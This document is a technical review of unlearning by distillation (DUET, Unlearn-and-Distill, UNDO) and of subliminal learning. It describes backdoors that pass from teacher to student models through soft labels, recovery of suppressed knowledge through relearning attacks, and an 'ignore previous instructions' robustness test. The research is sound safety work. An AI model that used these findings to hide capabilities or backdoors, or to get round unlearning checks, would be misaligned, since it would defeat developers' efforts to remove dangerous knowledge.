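In *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026), the teacher is the original model with an instruction to behave as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student is the same model without the instruction, and it trains to reproduce the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at the start of each answer. Training takes very little data, with a forget set of 100 questions (1,319 tokens in total) and a retain set of 914 tokens. On 500 test questions, the overlap between a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers and the correct answers fell from 39.99 to 5.98 on a 100-point scale, while the model's general knowledge score stayed the same.

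The student's results also depended on its teacher here. With the carefully written prompt, the teacher had an overlap score of 4.52, close to the student's 5.98. When a cruder prompt told the teacher not to answer any question, the student scored 25.59 and lost much of the knowledge it should have kept. Adding two conventionally unlearned models as further teachers made the student worse on both overlap and retained knowledge.

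DUET's main robustness test was a prompt that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. This almost completely defeated the prompted teacher, whose overlap score rose from 4.52 to 37.62. The student's score rose only from 5.98 to 7.27, because the student had no hidden instruction to ignore. The unlearning also worked in a different format, in which the model had to continue passages about Harry Potter instead of answering questions. The score fell from 26.48 before unlearning to 7.14 after, but the model also got worse at continuing passages on other subjects.

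These tests show that the refusal no longer depends on the prompt, but none of them retrains the student. The student began with all of the original weights and trained on only about 2,200 tokens. In the oracle-matching experiment, the reference model trained on about two billion tokens of an oracle's predictions and still relearned Korean quickly. DUET's much shorter training probably did not remove the books from the weights, and a fine-tuning attack could check this directly.

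As the oracle-matching experiment showed, even a proven guarantee about a model's outputs would not answer that question. Dine and Furon correct a classifier's logits using two simple statistical models, one of all the training data and one of only the retain data. Under stated conditions, they prove upper bounds on the average KL divergence between the corrected classifier and an ideal retrained one. An optional last step distills the correction into the existing weights.

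## Why training on outputs can leave a hidden capability behind

A fresh student behaves much like the unlearned model that taught it, yet relearns the forgotten capability more slowly. One explanation is an argument with four premises:

1. Different weights can give the same outputs.
2. The speed of relearning depends on the weights.
3. A fresh student gets information about its teacher only through the teacher's outputs.
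4. If those outputs do not express the capability, nothing trains the student to build the machinery behind it.

If all four hold, the student learns the wanted behaviour and gets no head start on learning the unwanted capability. The claims about weights are easy to support. The claim that a student cannot learn what its teacher does not express is much less certain, because language models sometimes acquire a trait from text with no visible connection to it.

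### Equal outputs, unequal weights

Suppose the earlier two-weight model takes an input x and outputs a·b·x. Having the capability means a·b = 1. Unlearning has set a to 0 but left b at 1, while a fresh student has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both models output zero for every input.

An attacker now trains each model with the loss ½(1 − ab)² and a learning rate of 0.1. Every step adds 0.1·(1 − ab)·b to a and 0.1·(1 − ab)·a to b.

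| Step | Suppressed model: a, b | a·b | Fresh student: a, b | a·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.01, 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.19, 1.009 | 0.19 | 0.020, 0.101 | 0.002 |

The suppressed model passes a·b = 0.5 at step 6 and the fresh student at step 31. The two start with different values of b and are otherwise identical. While a is 0, b doesn't affect the output, but it determines how fast a can grow.

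More training on the correct outputs would not fix this. If the target is zero and the model already outputs zero, the gradient is zero for both weights, and b stays at 1 however long training lasts. The reference model that imitated an oracle may have been in a similar position. Once its KL loss was close to zero, further training would have done little to change whatever structure remained.

Training on outputs doesn't always leave such a remnant, though. In this model, gradient descent with very small steps keeps b² − a² constant, so training a reference model with a = 0.79 and b = 1.27 to output zero would leave it with a = 0 and b = 1. If a and b had started out equal, they would have shrunk together, and the head start would have disappeared with the behaviour.

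The attacker's choice of optimizer also matters. Adam, which is widely used, rescales updates so that every weight moves by a similar amount. Its first step would raise a to 0.1 in both models, giving products of 0.1 and 0.01, so the suppressed model would be ahead by a factor of ten instead of a hundred.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, describe the same problem for networks of any size. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the outputs by about JΔθ, so any Δθ for which JΔθ = 0 has no first-order effect on them. One of their networks has more than 100,000 weights, but they record only 50,000 output values, ten for each of 5,000 images. At least half of the independent directions in which the weights can move therefore have no first-order effect on the recorded outputs.

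This count does not apply to the language experiment of Lee and colleagues, where billions of text positions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens give far more output numbers than the model has weights. Zhang and Chen note that J can have invisible or nearly invisible directions even in that case, but the main evidence for language models is the oracle-matching experiment.

### Capabilities as distributed structure

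In Bruce W. Lee's explanation, training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights end up supporting many behaviours. What people regard as one capability arises from this shared structure and has no separate part of the network to itself. Lee loosely compares the weights to a sufficient statistic, a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to a given estimate. Removing one capability would mean reworking the summary, which gets harder the more structure has to change.

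On this account, a fresh student relearns slowly because it never built the structure. Lee adds a second explanation and calls it speculative. Neural networks interpolate within the range of their training data, so if the teacher's outputs show only safe behaviour, the student learns to cover that range. The hidden capability might lie outside it, in which case reaching it would require extrapolation.

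The comparison between the fresh student and the matched reference model supports the claim about inherited structure. The interpolation idea is harder to test because nobody can measure whether a capability lies within the range that a set of outputs covers. For instance, multiplication is repeated addition, so a student that has learned addition well might need to learn little more to multiply.

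Lee also applies the argument to a model with unsafe goals that don't show in its outputs. Lee expects that distilling it into a fresh student would give a better chance of getting a safe model, because the student would learn only the safe behavior in the teacher's outputs. This depends heavily on hidden traits not transferring when the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, for which Lee cites research on subliminal learning.

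### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student that started as the same model and trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about it, which Zhang and Chen restate as a local result. The teacher and student must start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher's weights change by a small amount Δθ, and the student then takes one sufficiently small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, including random noise.

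The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔθ. With a squared-error loss, the student's step δθ is proportional to JᵀJΔθ. Its component along the teacher's move is therefore proportional to

Δθᵀ · JᵀJΔθ = ‖JΔθ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's change is visible in the outputs. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) gives the change in squared distance between the two models as ‖δθ‖² − 2δθᵀΔθ, which is negative if the student's step δθ is small enough and its component along Δθ is positive. If the teacher's change was a gradient step that strengthened a trait, the student's step strengthens that trait too.

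This would be bad for unlearning because an unlearned teacher still has the hidden structure in its weights, and a student whose weights move towards the teacher's may acquire some of that structure along with the visible behaviour.

A second example shows why it matters that the student and teacher start from the same values. A network has one trainable weight, u = 1, and two outputs, 2u and 3u. Training the teacher on the second output raises its u to 1.5, so its outputs become 3 and 4.5. A student with the same starting values is trained to match only the first output, which also brings its u to 1.5 and its second output to 4.5. Another student starts with different random values, so its outputs are 2u and −u. Matching the first output also brings its u to 1.5, but its second output moves from −1 to −1.5, away from the teacher's.

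The theorem covers a single small training step from starting weights that the teacher and student share. It doesn't guarantee that a long training run will keep moving the student toward the teacher, and a teacher that has gone through months of pretraining is very far from its starting weights.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The student's training data includes no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher, but it can recognize digits afterwards.

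*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this with three auxiliary outputs and 100 random seeds. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved the match with the teacher to the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way in 78% of the steps. When this small shared component was removed from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the match with the teacher improved just as before. We therefore can't tell from a falling distillation loss whether a student is also learning something else.

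The effect vanished when the student and teacher started from different weights. In the version reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a student with the teacher's initial weights reached 75.2%, and one with different initial weights reached 9.5%. Training only the layers shared by the digit and auxiliary outputs gave 73.1%, while training only the auxiliary output layer gave 8.4%, the same as no distillation. The knowledge passed through the shared layers, much as it passed through u in the illustration.

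These starting weights were random, so a student with random weights is not necessarily fresh in the sense the argument depends on. If a developer initializes the student with the random seed once used for the reference model, the student and teacher share a starting point. Long pretraining may weaken the effect, but drawing a new seed takes no extra effort.

A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher does not always pick up the teacher's hidden traits. Zhang and Chen trained networks to classify digits and pictures of clothing, then trained the teacher further to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started as a copy of the network before this change and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs. In small convolutional networks, the student picked up almost none of the confusion. In a narrow fully connected network, it made the error about 41% as often as the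 teacher, and students in wider versions picked up less. How much of a hidden behaviour passes to the student depends on how much that behaviour shares weights with the outputs the student is trained to match.

Transfer also weakened when the teacher had moved too far from the starting point it shared with the student. In the experiments with auxiliary outputs, the student's accuracy rose with this distance at first, then fell because the first-order approximation behind the theorem no longer held.

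### A new skill from unrelated text

A capability might be harder to transfer than a preference for owls, which is a small thing to pass on to a student that already knows what an owl is. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with the task of predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no language model could have learned from its training data. The network has 420 parameters and turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher, a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed 50,000 examples to learn the task well.

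The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers discarded all text containing digits or words from the task prompt. They trained another copy of the same model on what remained, using the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. They applied the same filter to these probabilities, so the student was not trained on the teacher's probabilities for digits.

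The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's predictions account for. The teacher reached 0.92, and the student trained on its soft labels reached 0.38. The best linear formula reaches 0.27, so the student had learned something about the network beyond a linear trend. A student trained on the tokens the teacher had written scored 0.00, though it did learn to answer with four whole numbers, which the original model did in only 0.1% of cases. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

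Sampled text was enough to transfer some other skills. One teacher learned to count letters with 95.2% accuracy, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. A backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a trigger appears, also transferred to students. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on soft labels for 90,000 number sequences, students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. With sampled tokens, the rate reached at most 17.0%, using a dataset fifty times as large.

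All of this makes the fourth premise look weaker. A student can learn a capability from text in which a reader could find no trace of it, and soft labels transmit more than sampled text. Unlearn-and-Distill uses soft labels over the entire vocabulary, for as much text as the original pretraining. If its student shared the teacher's weights, we would have good reason to expect some of the hidden capability to transfer to it.

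The protection would then have to come from the fresh weights. Dubiński and colleagues have one result on this, from training Nemotron, a model from another family, on the letter-counting teacher's answers. Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control and 9.8% before training, although direct training on letter counting brought it to 80.9%. The capability clearly did not transfer, but the student trained on sampled tokens, and a student of a different model might do better with soft labels.

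### Information that a student does not absorb

A trait can fail to pass from teacher to student because the teacher's outputs contain no information about it, or because the student's training does not extract that information. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found cases where the outputs contained the information but training did not extract it.

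In these experiments, the teacher's trait came from a hidden instruction, such as to love cats. Suppose we give the original model some instruction s and measure how well it predicts the numbers the teacher wrote. The expected loss is a constant plus the KL divergence between the teacher and the model with instruction s. This divergence is zero if s is the teacher's own instruction, so no other instruction can do better. In principle, then, one could identify the teacher's instruction from its numbers.

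The SALVE method searches for the instruction behind the data. It first optimizes a string of 128 artificial tokens where the instruction would go, then asks the model to put this string into words and keeps the wording that best predicts the data. On number sequences from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 18 of the 20 instructions it recovered named the right animal, while seven common prompt-optimization methods never named it.

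SALVE also recovered the teacher's preferred animal from the number sequences of two Llama 3 models, even though students trained on those sequences in the usual way showed almost no subliminal learning. The preference appeared in the Llama students when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's instruction or trained only the layer that turns tokens into vectors.

The fourth premise therefore has to mean that the student's own training can't extract the capability from the teacher's outputs. It isn't enough that those outputs look free of the capability, or that one student failed to learn it from them. A different training procedure may succeed where the usual one fails.

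However, SALVE had advantages in these experiments that a fresh student would lack. It recovered the instruction by running the model that had written the numbers, which someone with only the distilled student does not have. The teachers were also acting on their trait while they wrote, whereas an unlearned teacher no longer shows its hidden capability. Nobody has tested whether SALVE could find such a capability.

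### Why the starting weights matter in language models

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activations by a roughly constant amount in one direction, known as a steering vector. The shift makes the model talk about cats. It also changes which numbers the model picks, in a way that depends on the model's particular weights. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar shift, which makes it talk about cats too if it started with the same weights.

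Different models have different accidental patterns. Blank and colleagues took steering vectors for ten traits from each of two models, Qwen and OLMo, and tested whether each vector helped its own model predict text. Both models' vectors helped on number sequences the same model had written, but OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

In the random-network task of Dubiński and colleagues, the student acquired a broader skill than a single steering vector could give it, because such a vector only adds a constant shift. The best vector matched the student on ordinary inputs, with an R² of 0.39. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's R² fell to 0.11 and the student's to 0.29.

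In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested the role of accidental structure by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer of the animal preference became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on meaningful associations between animals and numbers. Accidental structure shared with the teacher is a concern for any student that keeps part of its teacher's weights, including the noised student in UNDO.

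### Transfer between different starting weights

Later experiments have shown that some transmission can occur when initializations differ, although Lee wrote that it fails in that case. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model told to love cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward.

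Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied the question most thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose pretraining they could compare. Some published models that were supposed to have different initial weights turned out to have the same ones, so Tang and colleagues retrained two of them. They then fine-tuned students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted the students that gave this animal a higher probability than any control student did.

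| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

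Transfer between unrelated models occurred in every comparison, but it was usually tiny. The strongest transfer in the Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

Soft labels gave a less reassuring result. With them, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In the comparisons that varied initial weights and pretraining data, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage.

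All of these students had already been pretrained, unlike the fresh student in Unlearn-and-Distill. Tang and colleagues also tried students from early in pretraining. A student with 2,000 steps of pretraining acquired almost nothing through soft labels from teachers built on later checkpoints, and the ability to acquire a preference appeared only between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. A fresh student would start without this ability, but it might develop it during distillation, before it had seen most of the teacher's soft labels.

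This could matter at larger scales. Pythia models train on about two million tokens per step, so 2,000 steps is about four billion tokens. The fresh students in Lee and colleagues' language experiment trained on about two billion, so they may have been too early in training to absorb hidden traits, while a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens would not be. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but the small experiments cannot rule out this possibility.

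Transfer between different models may often have been less hidden than the term "subliminal" suggests. The students' training text never mentioned the animal, but the soft labels still included the teacher's probabilities for its name. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, and almost none of the transfer from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one remained. Most of the preference had therefore passed through the names' probabilities, which can happen without shared starting weights.

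## How forgotten knowledge can leak through the teacher's predictions

A student with fresh weights does not inherit its teacher's hidden structure, but it still trains on all the information in the teacher's probabilities, including facts that never appear in the training text. In the best-known demonstration, ten years before Unlearn-and-Distill, Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher on all ten handwritten digits, then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, or 86.8%.

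Most of the remaining errors came from the student's bias for 3, a constant that the network adds to that digit's logit. The student had learned a very low bias because 3 was never the right answer in its training. When Hinton and colleagues raised this bias by 3.5, the student recognized 996 threes (98.6%) but made 22 more errors on the other nine digits. They also trained a student on only 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of all test images, but only 13.2% after they lowered the biases for 7 and 8.

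The bias is a problem for unlearning because a test of the unadjusted student would have understated what it had learned about the missing digits, and an attacker could change one or two numbers and recover most of what the test missed.

The student learned about 3s from the soft labels of other digits. Hinton and colleagues describe a 2 to which the teacher gives a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, while another 2 might get the reverse. Across thousands of images, such differences show which strokes make a digit look like a 3. At a temperature of 1, probabilities this small hardly affect the loss. At a temperature of 20, which Hinton and colleagues used for their main digit result, the first 2's label has "3" at half the probability of "2", because 10^(−6/20) is 0.50, and "7" at 0.35 times the probability of "2".

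Most subliminal learning requires the student and teacher to share weights, but this student was smaller than its teacher, so the two did not. However, nothing had suppressed the teacher's ability to recognize 3s. The experiment therefore resembles filtering the distillation text and leaving the teacher as it is.

### Recovering memorized facts

A student can partly assemble a 3 from strokes it has seen in other digits, but random facts have no shared parts to build from. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) randomly assigned points in a plane to three classes and trained a small network until it classified all of them correctly. They then trained new networks of the same kind on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Students trained on hard labels got about 30% right, roughly what guessing would give, while those trained on the teacher's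 soft labels got about 50%.

Because the classes were random, the student's training points contained no information about the classes of the other points. The extra accuracy had to come from the teacher's probabilities. To memorize a point, a network has to raise the probability of the right class, and this usually changes its predictions for neighbouring points too.

For a linear model, the leak can be complete. Suppose the teacher computes the logit z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and chooses class A if z is positive and class B if it is negative. With two classes, a soft label determines the logit exactly, so a student can work out that the input (1, 0) has a logit of 2 and the input (0, 1) a logit of −1. These logits are the two weights, so the student can calculate that the held-out input (1, 1) has a logit of 1 and belongs to class A. Hard labels would show only that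 w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, which isn't enough to determine the class of (1, 1).

Behrens and Zdeborová found the same thing with 1,600 weights. When the teacher had memorized about 2,000 random items and the student saw the logits for 80% of them, the student had roughly one equation per weight and got at least 99% of the other items right. This happened well below the teacher's capacity, which was more than 3,000 items.

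The student recovers the teacher's function in this way, meaning its outputs for every possible input. A perfect copy of that function won't contain a fact that unlearning has removed from all those outputs. But if the unlearned teacher still outputs the fact under some unusual prompt, a student that copies the function well enough will too, even if that prompt never occurs in its training text.

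Behrens and Zdeborová also tried a task with an underlying rule, addition modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks often memorize such pairs first and learn the rule much later, so the researchers stopped training early to get a teacher that had memorized its pairs without learning the rule.

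At a temperature of 10, a student that saw enough of the teacher's training pairs answered all the remaining ones correctly. On pairs the teacher had never trained on, it did no better than the teacher, even though it trained five times as long. The student had therefore picked up the teacher's memorized answers rather than the rule. At a temperature of 0.1, soft labels are almost the same as hard labels, and the student's results no longer depended on the teacher. Some of these students eventually found the rule by themselves.

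High temperatures also let students learn from less data, so a developer who raised the temperature for that reason might leak more of what the teacher had memorized. Lee and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which gives very small probabilities little weight but doesn't reduce the weight of large ones.

The leak also occurred in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The teacher memorized 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each labeled with one of 1,000 random classes. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the remaining sequences, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This is weaker evidence about fresh students, because the teacher and students all started from pretrained GPT-2 models, and some of the transfer may have depended on shared weights.

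Behrens and Zdeborová also tested which part of the soft labels was responsible. In a small network, they removed all examples of one class from the student's training data, and the student could still recognize some members of that class. Its performance suffered badly when they also set the probability of that class to zero in the labels of the remaining examples. To prevent this kind of leak, a developer has to change the teacher's predictions on harmless examples as well as removing the harmful ones.

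### Stories about trees and the location of a data center

Unlearn-and-Distill leaked forgotten knowledge in a test on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories for training very small language models. The researchers unlearned a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled the teacher into a student. The student was vulnerable to relearning attacks, which the researchers thought would not have happened with filtered training data. In a related preliminary test, they removed the forget data from the distillation text, and the student still did well on those data. The same approach worked when the forget data were Korean. The researchers published no figures for any of these tests, so the size of the leak is unclear.

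Addie Foote, a co-author of the paper, attributed the difference to how much the forget text resembles the retain text. Korean and English contexts have little in common, so predictions on English reveal little about Korean, but trees can turn up in almost any children's story. In a story where a bird "flew up into the sky", a model that knows about trees will also give "tree" a high probability as the last word. A filter would keep this story because it doesn't mention trees, but the soft label would teach the student that birds fly into trees.

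In Foote's example, a company has data centers in two places, Y and Z, and a developer wants a model to forget the one in Y. The developer removes every sentence that reveals the one in Y but keeps a harmless one: "The company's data center is in Z." For the last word, the teacher might give Y and Z a probability of 0.45 each and divide the remaining 0.10 among other places.

A student that knows only about Z might give Z a probability of 0.89, Y 0.01 and the other places the same 0.10. In ordinary training, its loss on this word would be −ln 0.89, or 0.12, and there would be no reason to learn about Y. In distillation, the loss is

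0.45 · ln(0.45 / 0.89) + 0.45 · ln(0.45 / 0.01) = 1.41

and the student can remove it only by raising the probability of Y to 0.45. It learns the secret location from a sentence that doesn't contain it. Since Y is one of the teacher's two most likely words, this would happen at a temperature of 1 as well.

This case is also hard to unlearn because the harmful and harmless sentences are identical up to the last word. A teacher that has learned to make flat predictions whenever a text looks harmful would either treat both sentences as harmful and lose Z, or treat both as harmless and reveal Y. To keep Z and forget Y, unlearning has to lower the probability of Y specifically. Korean is easier to unlearn because a word or two usually identifies the language.

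### Is distillation a way of filtering?

Fabien Roger, who had developed the relearning test on separate facts with Aghyad Deeb, asked whether distilling an unlearned model really differs from filtering data. Roger was thinking mainly of RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on forget text. Roger argued that a model unlearned with RMU roughly produces noise when the text looks harmful and otherwise predicts as before. Distilling it should then have about the same effect as using a classifier to filter out harmful training text and distilling the original model on the rest.

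If so, a developer could train the classifier directly on the same small set of labels. The classifier's output for each token of the training text would then determine whether to use the original model's probabilities as the target, or instead to use noise or skip the token.

Foote replied with the data-center example. Filtering followed by ordinary pretraining would protect the location, because the model would train only on the word Z, but filtering followed by distillation would not protect it, because the teacher's soft label contains Y. In Foote's view, distilling an unlearned teacher is closer to filtered pretraining, because unlearning changes the teacher's predictions. Foote doubted that a classifier could easily find the sentences that leak, because the revealing word might not be the teacher's top prediction.

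Roger accepted that filtering could leak in this way but suspected that RMU would too. Wherever an RMU model does not produce noise, Roger expected its probabilities to be nearly the same as the original model's, and therefore to reveal the same facts. Roger was only about 60% sure of this. Foote agreed that the model probably produces noise on harmful text, but guessed that its small differences from the original on harmless text are important.

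The TinyStories results fit Roger's suspicion fairly well. Filtering the text failed, and so did unlearning the teacher, as one would expect if the unlearned teacher still made its old predictions in stories without trees. But the team did not say which unlearning method it used, and a teacher that had forgotten too little would give the same result. The weak RMU teacher in the arithmetic experiment may also have forgotten too little.

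Roger's description of RMU as "noise if harmful, otherwise normal" does not match the RMU models in the Korean experiment, and it fits the MaxEnt models better. Every RMU run of Lee and colleagues clearly worsened the model's predictions on English, while MaxEnt, which flattens predictions on forget text, barely changed them. But an average loss can hide large changes at a few important words, such as the name of a city, and Foote's argument depends on those changes.

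An experiment with two fresh students could settle the question. The first would train on the unlearned teacher's probabilities, as in Unlearn-and-Distill. The second would train on those probabilities only where they are close to noise, and on the original model's probabilities everywhere else. The students' training would differ only in how unlearning changes the teacher's probabilities on harmless text. If both students relearned equally slowly, those changes would not matter and a classifier could replace the unlearning step. If the second student relearned faster, Foote would be right.

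The forget and retain text would have to be similar, as in TinyStories or arithmetic, because with Korean both students would probably relearn slowly. Foote told Roger that the team had not run experiments on this, and the question still seems open. The models in these settings are small, so testing it would take little compute.

Bruce W. Lee defended unlearning on more practical grounds. He argued that a developer can observe an unlearned model's behaviour and keep adjusting it until the harmful behaviour is gone before distilling it, whereas the effects of a data filter become visible only after the full training run. Roger objected that current unlearning is shallow, so a model that refuses to help with a bioweapon may still make informative predictions on biology texts in the pretraining data. He thought that checking whether the model produces noise on such texts would be a better test,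 but only about as informative as checking whether a classifier detects them.

Roger's objection is convincing when it comes to leakage. The student trains on the teacher's predictions for billions of words of ordinary text, not on the teacher's answers to a safety test. Before distilling, a developer should therefore inspect the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text, including harmless passages where a dangerous word would naturally come next.

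### Soft labels and sampled text

A student can also train on text generated by the teacher, with each sampled token as a hard label. One token from Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 carries at most 18 bits of information, whereas a soft label gives a probability for every token. A continuation with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in sampled text.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training for two hidden properties. Some teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic". Others had trained on science questions from either GPQA or ARC-Challenge. The students trained on either number sequences or answers to general questions, and learned from either the teacher's sampled text or its 1,000 highest logits at each position.

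The results below are averages over four students from the Qwen and Gemma families. The refusal rates are also averages over four triggers.

| Student's training | Refusals with trigger | GPQA accuracy | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 2.19% | 26.25% | 72.74% |
| Numbers, sampled text | 2.12% | 29.42% | 75.09% |
| Numbers, soft labels | 9.91% | 28.15% | 74.66% |
| Answers, sampled text | 1.31% | 31.06% | 75.90% |
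| Answers, soft labels | 31.03% | 31.06% | 75.24% |

The teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Students that learned from sampled text refused 1.72% of such requests on average, slightly less than the base models, so the backdoor did not pass to them. Students that learned from soft labels refused 20.47% on average. The highest rate, 85.5%, came from a trigger made of the words "name", "difference" and "many", which are common in the training questions. The same student refused 1.5% of the time when trained on sampled text instead.

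Knowledge of the science questions passed about equally well through both channels. The GPQA gains are small in absolute terms, since five percentage points is only about ten of the test's 198 questions. ARC gives better evidence. The smallest Qwen student rose from 50.00% to 57.25% after training on answers sampled from a teacher that had been trained on ARC questions, but scored 49.23% when the teacher had not.

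Mansurov and colleagues explain the difference by how often each property affects the teacher's output. Training on science questions changes a model's predictions in many contexts, so traces of it show up in almost any text the model writes. A backdoor stays inactive until the trigger appears, so text sampled without the trigger contains little evidence of it. The backdoor may still slightly change the teacher's full probabilities. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI agents that learned from a teacher's sampled actions. The students picked up a general tendency towards destructive actions despite keyword filtering. They did not pick up a policy that depended on a trigger, though the teacher had learned that policy only weakly.

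A capability that unlearning has suppressed is more like the backdoor, because the teacher does not show it in ordinary use. This would make soft labels the riskier channel for Unlearn-and-Distill. The comparison is limited because a backdoored teacher still refuses whenever the trigger appears, while a thoroughly unlearned teacher should have no simple trigger. All the students were also pretrained models, some with the same starting weights as the teacher, and most of the results come from a single training run.

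In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a student picked up less of its teacher's memorized text from soft labels than from text sampled from the teacher. The teacher had 12 billion parameters and was trained on a million web passages, and the student had 1.4 billion parameters. A passage counted as memorized if a model could continue its first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that a small model trained without a teacher had not. A student trained on soft labels picked up 18 of them, and one trained on sampled text picked up 2.7 times as many. Raising the temperature reduced memorization, whereas in the modular-addition experiment it had increased the leak.

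The two findings are compatible because the students trained under different conditions. Behrens and Zdeborová tested the student on facts it had never seen, which it could learn only from the teacher's probabilities. Borkar and colleagues trained their students on soft labels for the memorized passages themselves. These labels spread some probability over alternative words, which makes exact repetition less likely. A student can also learn a dangerous fact without being able to recite the passage it came from, so a low rate of verbatim memorization is weak evidence that a capability has been removed.

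Sampled text has its own risk because the teacher may write out what it has memorized. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on translations written by a teacher. The students never saw the original translations, yet they reproduced 3.4% more of them exactly than models of the same size trained on the originals. The students also scored 57% higher on a measure of how much memorized text can be extracted.

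Leaks in text the teacher writes are easier to find than leaks in its soft labels. In the data-center example, a teacher that completed the sentence many times would name Y in about 45% of its answers, and a keyword search could remove them. The soft label contains the same information, but a search of the training text would not find it. Roger suggested that training on text written by a model that refuses to discuss harmful topics would probably make the student more robust but distillation less efficient.

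One compromise is to keep soft labels but remove their smallest values. Behrens and Zdeborová found that this reduced what students learned about held-out items, and they suspect that labels with only the largest probabilities might not pass on memorized facts. But the refusal backdoors passed through labels that contained only the teacher's top 1,000 tokens. Truncation would not protect the data center either, because Y is among the two most likely words and would remain after almost any cutoff.

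## Starting from a noised copy, and what it costs

Unlearn-and-Distill trains its fresh student for as many steps as the reference model's pretraining took, and few developers would train that long to remove one capability. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a variant that needs less compute, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher. A lightly damaged copy needs little training to repair but keeps much of the structure behind the hidden capability. With heavy damage, both the training required and the robustness are close to those of a fresh student.

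### How UNDO works

After ordinary unlearning, the developer copies the teacher and adds noise to every weight in the copy. The developer then trains this student the same way as the fresh student in Unlearn-and-Distill.

The formula for the damage is

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

where θ_suppressed stands for the teacher's weights and N for random noise. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, the student is an exact copy of the teacher. With α = 1 and β = 1, it is a fresh student, because the noise comes from Xavier initialization, a standard way of choosing a new network's random weights.

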